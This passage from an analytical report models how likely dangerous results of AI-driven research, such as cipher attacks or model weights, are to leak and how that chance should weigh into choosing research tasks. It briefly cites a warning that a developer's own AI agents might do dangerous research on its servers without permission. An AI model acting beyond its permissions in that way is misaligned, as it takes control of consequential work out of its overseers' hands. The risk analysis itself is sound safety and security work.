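At the lowest of these values, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure, compared with about 42 at the highest. Over the four years that US federal agencies have to replace their encryption, a group of ten would have between a 0.02 and a 1 per cent chance of giving a result away, and a group of 1,000 would have between a 1.6 and a 58 per cent chance.

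Grimes also modelled groups that shrink as members die. Three days after the paper came out, a comment by nmrqip (2016), *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had put this changing number of people into a formula that works only for a constant rate. Some of his curves for the probability that a secret had come out rose and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes agreed the same day. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced *t*φ with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the rate as it changes. His main results assumed a constant number of people, so the mistake didn't affect them.

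The small number of cases is a more serious problem. In the same online discussion, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general value of *p* from three examples when one was more than 50 times the other two. Chris Bauch, the paper's handling editor, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest.

Using the lowest value is cautious for showing that huge conspiracies fail, but it is the most optimistic choice for a developer judging whether its secret is safe.

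The philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that the sample is biased as well as small. All three secrets in it came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so *p* could be too high. But Grimes also counted each institution's whole staff, where Hagen would count only people in a position to find out, and this makes *p* too low. If 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew enough to expose PRISM, *p* would be a hundred times higher, at 409 in a million.

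Hagen also reports an objection by another philosopher, M Dentith, that the three whistleblowers came across the wrongdoing while working nearby, and that none had taken part in it. A developer should therefore set *N* to the number of people who could find the result on its systems, even if it has told only ten people.

Grimes's cases are a poor guide to spying because all three ended in public exposure by someone with a moral objection. Few people would feel a duty to publish a way to break encryption, which should make *p* lower. But a spy's employer keeps what it receives secret, so the model doesn't account for that kind of leak. Los Alamos had four known spies among some 2,000 people over about two years, a rate of roughly 1,000 in a million per person per year. That is four times Grimes's highest value and over 200 times his lowest.

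### Why a security level is not a yearly probability

The intrusion rate depends on both how often attackers try and how good the defences are. A defence that meets Dean's standard of stopping 95 per cent of attempts has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of failing at least once in 20 independent attempts.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success if the defence stops 95% | If it stops 99% |
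|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 6 | 26% | 6% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

For model weights, Dean gives the attacker up to two months. If a new attempt began every two months, a company that met his standard would still have a 26 per cent chance of losing its weights within a year and a 71 per cent chance within four years.

RAND gives a similar warning about the scores in its 2024 report on weights. Each score rates how likely one operation is to succeed with a given method, and many operations together have a better chance. The scores also can't serve as escape rates because they describe an attack on an average technology company with only basic security, and because they count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never gets them.

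The monthly rate is the number of attempts per month multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Five attempts a year at 5 per cent each come to about 2 per cent a month, the invented figure for intrusion. Fifty a year would come to about 21 per cent a month and raise the twelve-month chance of escape in the illustration from 62 to 96 per cent. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 routine operations a year, but outsiders don't know how many they aim at any one developer, and that number could change the result more than any other unknown.

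Attempts may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the defences have a hole every attacker would find, and otherwise no attacker can get in. The chance of a breach is then 5 per cent whether there is one attempt or 20. The actual chance for 20 attempts probably lies between 5 and 64 per cent, though it could be higher if attackers learn from their failures.

### How little a clean record proves

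A developer might prefer to estimate the rate from experience, but the rate may be above zero even if none of its guarded results has ever leaked. Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have never seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if nothing has gone wrong in *n* operations, the risk per operation could still be as high as 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The rule works well when *n* is above 30.

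For a result that has stayed secret for *t* months, the matching limit on the monthly escape rate is about 3/*t*. This is the constant rate *r* that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of no escape in that time. Setting exp(−*rt*) = 0.05 gives *r* = −ln(0.05)/*t*, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

| Months without an escape | Upper limit on the monthly rate | Chance of escape in the next 12 months at that rate |
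|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 25% | 95% |
| 24 | 12.5% | 78% |
| 60 | 5% | 45% |

Six months without an escape are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.5 escapes a month, which means a 39 per cent chance of at least one escape in any given month. A developer would need 25 years without an escape to rule out a rate above 0.01 a month.

Engineers get round this by testing many copies at once. A workshop presentation from NASA (2023) applies the same formula to 231 electronic parts that ran for 1,000 hours each without a failure, which counts as 231,000 hours of evidence. A developer with 20 secrets could try to count six months without a leak as 120 months of evidence. But if all 20 are on one server, a single break-in could expose all of them, so the developer has closer to six months of evidence.

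Adding up separate limits for each route would also be a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits makes the total more pessimistic than the intended 5 per cent level. Four routes with a limit of 3/*t* each would give 12/*t*. But if the result hasn't escaped by any route, the limit on all four together is still 3/*t*.

All of this assumes that the developer would notice an escape. In spring 2016 a CIA employee stole much of the agency's collection of hacking tools. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), the agency found out a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had them. The task force wrote that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead, the CIA might still not have known.

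For a single result, if there is even a small chance of missing an escape, a clean record may not limit how high the escape rate could be. Suppose the developer would notice nine escapes in ten. If the result were certain to escape, the developer would have a 10 per cent chance of seeing nothing, so a clean record can't rule out even a 100 per cent escape rate at the 95 per cent level. A developer that can't detect someone leaving with half a page of text memorised should put almost no weight on never having seen it happen.

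### When one failure exposes everything

The CIA theft also shows why leaks are often correlated. The agency had not divided most of its sensitive hacking tools into compartments, users shared administrators' passwords, and old data stayed available indefinitely, so one employee could take many tools at once.

Suppose a developer holds ten results, each with a 10 per cent chance of escaping this year. If they escape independently, the developer has a 65 per cent chance of losing at least one, but almost no chance of losing all ten. If they share one store and any thief would take everything, the chances of losing at least one and of losing all ten are both 10 per cent. The expected number of losses is one in both cases. Which case is worse depends on how much harm each additional loss adds. Ten ways into one bank are hardly more dangerous than one, but ten results that break ten different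 systems could leave defenders with too many repairs to make at once.

Routes can be correlated too. A careless company probably has indiscreet staff, weak passwords and poor filters on its training data. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be careful, with a total escape rate of 2 per cent a month, or careless, with a rate of 14 per cent. The average is still 8 per cent, as in the illustration, but the chance of escape is 51 per cent within a year instead of 62, and 81 per cent within four years instead of 98. Averaging the rates before using the formula overstates the long-run risk because a careful developer may keep the secret for years.

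In this example, a year with no known escapes lowers an outsider's probability that the company is careless from 50 to 19 per cent, provided the developer would have noticed an escape.

### Rates that change over time

Few escape rates stay constant, so the corrected version of Grimes's formula adds up the rate over the whole period. Grimes used this version again in a 2021 paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

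Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the total rate is 10 per cent in the first month, before the developer removes stray copies, 2 per cent a month for the rest of the year, and 4 per cent a month once repair work begins.

| Time since the result | Rates added up | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.10 | 10% |
| 12 months | 0.32 | 27% |
| 48 months | 1.76 | 83% |

The first month accounts for nearly a third of the first year's risk, so removing the stray copies within a week reduces that risk a lot for little effort. Over four years, most of the risk comes from the repair work.

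A constant rate fits publication especially badly because publication is a decision, often with a set date. If we replace the 3 per cent a month in the original illustration with a 30 per cent chance that the developer publishes at the end of month six, the chance of escape within a year is still 62 per cent. But the chance of escape before the publication decision is 26 per cent, compared with 38 per cent over the same period under the constant rate. For users who need five months to protect themselves, that difference matters more than the yearly total. Model releases also have dates, and a developer can treat each one as a separate chance of escape.

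### Partial leaks

The CIA thief probably didn't get everything. The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks lacked the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools. The folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools even though the newer ones in Gold would have been easier to use.

A leak counts as an escape only if it includes enough to use. Each route's escape rate is therefore its leak rate multiplied by the share of leaks that would be usable. If intruders break in at a rate of 2 per cent a month but get a working copy only half the time, the escape rate is 1 per cent a month. This calculation treats every leak as separate, although a spy may combine several unusable leaks over time into something usable.

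The usable share should be close to one for a compact finding, which one person can memorise, and much lower for a large system.

### Estimates for a compact finding and a large system

The following ranges are judgements, since nobody has measured these rates. They apply to a dangerous result that about ten people can access and that the developer doesn't intend to publish. The compact finding is half a page of mathematics, and the large system is a 50,000-line attack program.

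The low figure for staff applies Grimes's highest value of *p* to ten people. The high figure roughly matches the 10 per cent chance, using Dean's higher share, that a group of ten includes a compromised person, spread over a year. The intrusion range is based on between one serious attempt every four years and five a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. The figures for publication and later models are guesses, as are the shares in the third column.

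| | Compact finding | Share of leaks that would also give away a large system | Large system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, per month | 0.02–1% | A quarter | 0.005–0.25% |
| Intrusion, per month | 0.1–2% | Half | 0.05–1% |
| Publication, per month | 0.1–1% | A fifth | 0.02–0.2% |
| Later models, per month | 0.1–1% | A tenth | 0.01–0.1% |
| **Chance of escape in 3 months** | 1–14% | | 0.3–5% |
| **In 12 months** | 4–45% | | 1–17% |
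| **In 4 years** | 14–91% | | 4–52% |

The large system is safer mainly because people can't memorize it and a published description wouldn't include the code. Its advantage is smallest against intruders, who can copy 50,000 lines almost as easily as one page once they reach the right server. The advantage could disappear if the central idea is short and a thief's own AI model can write the rest.

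Both extremes of the range are plausible, because a careless company is likely to be careless about most things. If the routes were unrelated, combining all the low figures and then all the high ones would make the range too wide. The range also leaves out results that a thousand employees can open, for which the original illustration is more accurate. At Grimes's highest value of *p*, it would take about 1,100 people to reach the illustration's staff rate of 2 per cent a month.

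With every route at its high figure for a compact finding, the one-year chance of escape is 45 per cent. Cutting intrusion to its low figure reduces that to 31 per cent, while cutting any other single route reduces it only to 38 or 39 per cent. Better information about attacks would therefore narrow the range most, and the developer already has much of it. Its security team knows how many attempts it has blocked and how far the intruders got, and its access logs show how many people can open the file.

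## How far the probability should discount or amplify a task's hazard

An escape probability doesn't settle whether anyone should ask an AI for a result. The person choosing tasks also needs to know how much harm an escape would do, and whether the people who got the result would have had it soon anyway. One formula combines these:

hazard = inside harm + (chance of escape within the defence window) × (outside harm) × (1 − chance that the recipients would have had it by then anyway)

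All harms are on one arbitrary scale.

The US government weighs similar factors when it decides whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it for its own use. Under the charter for these decisions, which the White House published in November 2017 (The Washington Times, 2017), officials must consider how widely people use the product, how severe the flaw is and how likely attackers are to find out about it. The charter lists questions for officials to answer but gives no method for turning the answers into a number.

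### What goes into each term

*Inside harm* is harm a result can do without leaving the group that holds it. An employee could misuse an attack on a cipher, or the company could use it against a rival. A biological design could infect the people testing it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that a developer's own AI agents might do dangerous research on its servers without permission.

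Inside harm doesn't require an escape, so it should be weighted by its own probability rather than by the probability of escape. If there is a 2 per cent chance that an insider does 500 points of harm, the expected inside harm is 10 points, however likely the result is to escape.

The chance of escape covers only the defence window, which depends largely on how people can repair the weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare software with locks. A software maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and knew of no complete remedy except replacing the whole lock system. A cipher is like software if an update can replace it, but like a lock if it is built into hardware.

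*Outside harm* is the average harm from an escape during that window. It falls as users protect themselves, though recorded traffic is still an exception. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. If the number of exposed users falls steadily to zero, an escape halfway through the window does a quarter of the harm of one on the first day, because half the time is left and, on average, half as many users are exposed during it.

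The last term discounts harm that the recipients could have done without the escape. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*. It varies so much between recipients that a single average can mislead. Suppose a foreign state could do 60 points of harm with an attack on a cipher and has an 80 per cent chance of finding the attack anyway, while criminals could do 40 points of harm and have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The escape then adds 12 points of expected harm from the state and 38 from the criminals. An escape most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

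The same holds in biology. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that publicising an easily found danger may do little harm if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, since they probably know about it already, but is risky if they are many and unskilled, because many of them could not have found it themselves.

### Whether a rival's behaviour should count

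Shevlane and Dafoe would not let a developer discount the harm further on the grounds that another AI company will soon publish or leak the same result. They accept a discount for what attackers would discover themselves or get from one another, but say that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore what others are about to publish and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

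Suppose five developers could each produce a result that would do 100 points of harm if it got out, and each would gain 30 points from producing it. Each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the others will let it out anyway, so each counts only 20 points of harm and goes ahead. If they had all counted the full 100 points, none of them would have gone ahead.

A developer with no influence over its rivals can reasonably object that it would give up the 30 points and the result would get out anyway. This objection is stronger for a small company than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which consult the same government and have just issued a joint statement. It makes sense for those two to discount a task's hazard for what a foreign agency would find, but not for each other's carelessness.

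### When the order of two tasks reverses

Suppose a developer wants to start with the less hazardous of two tasks. Task A would produce a compact finding, such as a mathematical attack, and task B would produce a large system, such as a long attack program. Neither task has any inside harm. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Task | Outside harm | Chance of escape | Chance recipients would have it anyway | Hazard |
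|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, compact finding | 100 | 60% | 50% | 30 |
| B, large system | 200 | 10% | 10% | 18 |
| A, with a shorter defence window | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |

The developer should start with task B, because its hazard is 18, against 30 for task A. A's results could do half as much damage as B's, and outsiders are much more likely to find them by themselves, but they are six times as likely to escape. If the developer considered only outside harm, it would start with A.

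Now suppose users can protect themselves against A sooner, so its chance of escape within the window falls to 20 per cent. Its hazard drops to 10, and A should come first after all.

That last step somewhat understates A's hazard, because a shorter window also gives outsiders less time to find the result independently. At a constant escape rate, cutting the chance of escape from 60 to 20 per cent requires shortening the window to about a quarter of its length. If independent discovery also happens at a constant rate, its chance falls from 50 to about 16 per cent. A's hazard is then 17, barely below B's 18.

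The original reversal is fragile too. With these harms and rediscovery chances, A is worse than B only if it is more than 3.6 times as likely to escape. In the previous section's rough estimates, a compact finding is 2.7 to 3.7 times as likely as a large system to escape within a year, which would leave the two tasks about level or make B worse. Over four years the ratio is lower still, because the compact finding's chance is approaching 100 per cent and has little room to rise. Size alone may therefore not reverse the order when one result could do twice the harm of the other.

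Harm inside the developer can also change which task looks better. If a disgruntled employee could use the attack program in B without taking it out of the company, and that adds 20 points, B's hazard rises to 38, above A's original 30.

### When every task has the same escape probability

Someone who can't tell which results are more likely to escape might give them all the same probability, which leaves their ranking by outside harm unchanged. If two results would do 100 and 200 points of harm, their expected harm is 30 and 60 at a 30 per cent chance of escape, and 90 and 180 at a 90 per cent chance. Discounting for what recipients would have had anyway can change the ranking, but the change is the same at either probability.

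People who disagree about how likely AI companies are to leak research results in general may still agree on which of two tasks to do first. Their views on leaks would lead them to different orders only if they disagreed about how much more likely one result is to leak than the other, for example because one is short enough to memorize.

The general level of the escape probability matters again once we count inside harm. Suppose task C has 30 points of inside harm and 50 of outside harm, task D has 5 of inside harm and 100 of outside harm, and recipients would not otherwise have had either result.

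| Chance of escape for both | Hazard of C | Hazard of D |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 25 |
| 50% | 55 | 55 |
| 80% | 70 | 85 |

A person who thinks results rarely escape should worry more about C than D, and the order reverses for someone who thinks they nearly always do. The probability of escape also determines whether a task is worth doing at all. If D would bring 40 points of benefit, it is worth doing when that probability is 20 per cent but not when it is 80.

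### Reasons to count more harm

People who fill in the formula with averages will often get too low a figure.

Someone who steals a method for breaking a cipher probably has a use in mind, while most people who learned it would do nothing with it, so it would be a mistake to judge the hazard by a typical recipient. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a set of top-secret NSA attack tools in 2016. The Washington Times reported the following year that attackers had used classified hacking tools the US government had lost to launch wide-scale attacks at home and abroad.

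It is better to estimate outside harm separately for each route, because a secret theft helps only the thief, while publication also reaches defenders. Suppose task A's 60 per cent chance of escape consists of a 20 per cent chance of theft, which would do 200 points of harm, and a 40 per cent chance of publication, which would do 50. The average is still 100 points per escape, but theft accounts for two-thirds of the expected harm even though publication is twice as likely.

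The chance of an escape also accumulates across tasks. A manager who approves ten tasks one at a time, each with a separate 10 per cent chance of escape, may not notice that the chance of at least one escape is 65 per cent, the same as for the ten stored results in the previous section. To keep that overall chance to 10 per cent, each task's chance would have to be about 1 per cent. Approving more tasks doesn't increase the expected harm of any single one, but results can do more harm in combination than separately.

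Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle. Many biological dangers require several pieces of information, and one piece is less hazardous when many of the others are still unknown. The hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and it may be a widely useful technique rather than an experimental result. An AI working through a list of research questions could supply several pieces in a month, each fairly harmless when reviewed alone, and one breach may then expose them all at once.

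Harm and escape probability tend to rise together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the properties that make an insight valuable, such as being compact and easy to apply in many places, also make it hard to secure. Valuable insights also attract thieves. Bostrom adds that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is worth having and try harder to get it. For example, one result might do 100 points of harm if it escaped and have a 10 per cent chance of escaping. A second result that would do twice the harm, and attracts enough extra attackers to double that chance, is four times as hazardous (40 points of expected harm against 10). A developer that assigns every result the average escape probability will make its largest errors on the most dangerous ones.

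Results that speed up AI research need an extra allowance, because much of their harm comes later, through other results. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a thief who stole two years of improvements could do with one chip what used to take eight. If a stolen training method advances a rival by six months, the rival may reach every dangerous ability six months sooner, and defenders would then lose six months of every defence window that depends on its progress.

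Clymer and colleagues point out that a leaked AI system might keep improving after the leak, and that thieves could use stolen AI software to build stronger systems without a large team of researchers. They are unsure whether such rapid improvement will happen. They also describe *adaptation lag*, a danger that doesn't require a leak. If AI advances very fast inside a company, safety measures and governments may not keep up. A faster training method can therefore cause great harm without leaking, even though nobody could use it to hurt anyone directly.

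Bostrom makes a related point about weapons. A country that leads in military technology may be unable to stay a few steps ahead by making new discoveries as old ones leak. If it can't keep secrets more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals, inventing faster leaves its lead unchanged and brings everyone to more destructive weapons sooner. He suggests that such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The same could be true of a company whose training methods leak within months, though slowing down would also lose it sales.

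### The danger of a perfectly kept result

A lower chance of escape doesn't mean a lower hazard if the people holding the result are themselves a danger. Whoever has the only working attack on common encryption could read other people's messages without their knowing. A company could use it to spy on competitors, and a government could use it to spy on journalists or the opposition.

Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders get their power mainly from access to secrets and so, unsurprisingly, see publication as a threat to national security. Bostrom himself thinks outsiders often have good reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. That applies to the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American communications. Its public warning doesn't remove the doubt, because it could warn people without disclosing the method.

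Harm of this kind lasts only as long as the holder has no rivals, so the expected harm grows as escape becomes less likely. Suppose sole possession of an attack would do 60 points of harm if it lasted and none if the attack got out. An escape would do 100 points, but the recipients would have done half of that anyway, so it adds 50. The hazard is then 60 × (1 − *p*) + 50 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of escape. Lowering *p* from 60 to 10 per cent raises the hazard from 54 to 59, so better security makes the result slightly more dangerous here.

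These numbers assume a holder that is likely to abuse its position. For a cipher, I expect most holders would do less harm than a criminal market would. But the worry grows as results become more powerful.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of AI abilities might strengthen defences and make power less concentrated. They still favour caution once AI systems can quickly improve enough to cause a catastrophe, until society has shown it can withstand one.

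A leak is a poor remedy for concentrated power because it helps criminals as much as the public. A developer can reduce the danger by telling several governments and independent experts that the result exists, so that no single holder can use it without being suspected. Helping users replace the affected system is better still, because it makes the attack useless to anyone who holds or steals it.

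### Three rules for deciding

A developer could use the formula as it stands, multiplying outside harm by the chance of escape. It could instead treat every result as if it were already public, or refuse any task whose result could do more than a set amount of harm. These rules lead to different judgments of tasks A and B. In the table, the first two rules keep the discount for what recipients would have had anyway, and the third rule's limit is 150 points.

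| Rule | Task A | Task B | Which to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the chance of escape | 30 | 18 | B |
| Treat as public | 50 | 180 | A |
| Refuse above 150 points of outside harm | Allowed | Refused | A only |

Multiplying the hazard by the probability of escape is the only one of the three approaches that gives a developer credit for good security. A company that halves the chance of a result escaping halves the hazard from escape, and can safely take on useful work that a careless company should leave alone. Multiplying also distinguishes a result that would be hard to steal from one that anybody could remember.

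Nobody has measured the probabilities, and the people who estimate them often want to do the task. A team that hopes to study a cipher can lower the hazard from 45 to 4 by choosing the bottom of the range in the previous section instead of the top. Bostrom expects scholars to be biased in favour of their own fields and suggests involving less prejudiced outsiders in decisions about which knowledge to pursue. A developer could likewise have its security team set the probability, without telling the team which values would let the project go ahead.

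Lewis and colleagues say uncertainty about the harm is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. If a result is equally likely to do 10 points of harm or 1,000, the expected harm is 505, far above the 100 that someone might pick as a compromise. They add that clarifying the hazard is very valuable, so a week spent finding out which figure is right may be worth more than a better estimate of the escape rate.

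Treating every result as public avoids arguments about how likely a leak is. It suits a developer that can't tell whether thieves have already broken into its systems, and it is nearly accurate for a compact finding that has to stay secret for a decade. It also forces people to ask early what they would do if everyone knew the result.

But this rule gives a developer no reason to improve its security, since it treats results kept in a locked room the same as results posted on a public web page. It would also rule out much work that could be done safely, such as building a large attack program to test a bank's defences. And it can underestimate the harm from a secret theft, which doesn't warn defenders as publication does.

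Withholding research that seems dangerous can also hurt defenders, as a case involving botulinum toxin shows. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of the toxin and said that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence because there was no known treatment. Lewis and colleagues explain that this also limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy therefore had less benefit than expected, and it delayed the discovery that the toxin was treatable.

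Refusing tasks above a fixed level of harm makes the most sense when the harm would be catastrophic. Nobody can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of escape from a 1 in 100,000 chance, and for a result that could kill millions, that difference determines whether to accept the task. A fixed limit is also harder to argue away when a competitor is about to announce something.

The limit only works if people can foresee the harm. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a study of a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so some people feared that a similar change could defeat the smallpox vaccine. Another group at the same institution said the result had been predictable and nobody should have attempted the work. Other experts thought the study had done a service by prompting research into drugs against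 smallpox, according to Lewis and colleagues. Both views could be right, but a limit on harm doesn't account for the benefit.

A written limit can also miss dangerous work. US policy on risky biology applied only to seven kinds of experiment on a listed set of organisms, and Lewis and colleagues find it easy to imagine hazardous research that the policy would not cover. An AI system makes such a limit easier to evade, because a user can split a forbidden task into several permitted ones. Bostrom objects more broadly that convenient exceptions to the norm of seeking and reporting the truth could weaken the norm.

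Each rule is most useful for a different kind of task. Multiplying the hazard by the probability of escape works for ordinary results, where a mistake is survivable and the developer has some evidence about its own security. For a compact finding with a defence window of many years, the developer loses little by assuming it will become public. A fixed limit is justified despite its drawbacks where the result could cause a catastrophe and no defence is foreseeable, as with a pathogen that nobody knows how to vaccinate against.

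### Defences first

A developer can often reduce a task's hazard by doing other work first. In the example, shortening task A's defence window cut its hazard from 30 to 17, even after accounting for the shorter time for rediscovery. If an AI can help users replace a cipher, it makes sense to ask for that help before asking for an attack on the cipher.

Some defences, such as the switchable systems that Goldwasser recommends, work against weaknesses that nobody has found yet. A bank that can change its cipher in a month has a defence window of about a month for any future attack on that cipher. According to Zvi, the Cryptography Incident Review Group also wants standards bodies to approve a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient.

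However, defenders may not hurry until a result reveals a real threat. Cloudflare had planned to finish its move to post-quantum encryption in 2029, but brought the date forward to 2027 "based on new information", according to WSOC-TV. A search that reveals a weakness can therefore shorten the time during which that weakness is dangerous. This is a good argument for searching when most users can move quickly once warned, but a weak one when they are already moving as fast as they can.

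The best time to search a system for flaws is before anyone depends on it. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published an attack on it, so the defence window lasted about a day. For software already in use, it is next best to let the people who can fix it search first. ITWeb reports that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, expanded to around 200 organisations and found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks.

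Defensive work can also be hazardous. Shevlane and Dafoe note that attackers can sometimes use the design of a detection system to avoid detection. A task to build a defence therefore needs its own hazard estimate, though that estimate will usually be lower.

### Security first

Better security lowers the escape probability of every later result, including unplanned ones. If a developer halved the chance of escape for both tasks in the example, A's hazard would fall from 30 to 15 and B's from 18 to 9. That would cut the total hazard by 24 points, compared with 13 from shortening A's window, and the reduction would grow with each further task.

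OpenAI and Anthropic say they have tightened security around their most capable models. A developer that expects to find something dangerous should take such steps before it starts looking.

How long to wait depends on the security measure. Starting a dangerous search today would be hard to justify if an isolated room could be ready tomorrow. The case for waiting is weaker when a level 5 facility would take years, since a foreign agency could find the weakness in the meantime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need such protection to begin planning now for the slow parts, such as buildings, staff vetting and suppliers. Until the protection is ready, a developer can work on tasks that need less of it and leave those with compact, valuable results until last.

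### Not asking

The remaining option is not to investigate the question. Bostrom lists investing less in discovering certain things among the ordinary responses to an information hazard, which need not involve censorship. Lewis and colleagues likewise recommend judging the hazard before the work begins, since late attempts to hide a result can draw attention to it.

With bird flu, people debated the hazard only after the result existed and had become known around the world. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his laboratory had made the H5N1 virus contagious between mammals. By 2018, H5N1 had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily between people. The papers were already written when a US advisory board recommended against publishing the work. Researchers then accepted a moratorium on similar experiments, which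 governments mostly lifted after they began checking proposals before funding them.

Leaving a question unasked works best when outsiders are unlikely to think of it, no good defence exists and the answer would bring little benefit. An unusual route to a more dangerous pathogen meets all three conditions, but an attack on a famous cipher meets none, because foreign agencies will certainly look for one, a replacement cipher is available and users gain from an early warning. OpenAI and Anthropic defended their tests in roughly this way.

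One developer's restraint also achieves little if a rival that is more optimistic about the benefits goes ahead, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. And a model may come across a dangerous result while working on something else, so even a developer that avoids dangerous questions needs somewhere safe to store such results.

When the decision is close, waiting has an advantage that the formula leaves out. A developer that postpones a question can still ask it next year, with better security and more users protected, but it can't undo getting the answer. The downside of waiting is greater the sooner others are likely to find the result, so a developer should review its list of postponed questions whenever a rival releases a stronger model.
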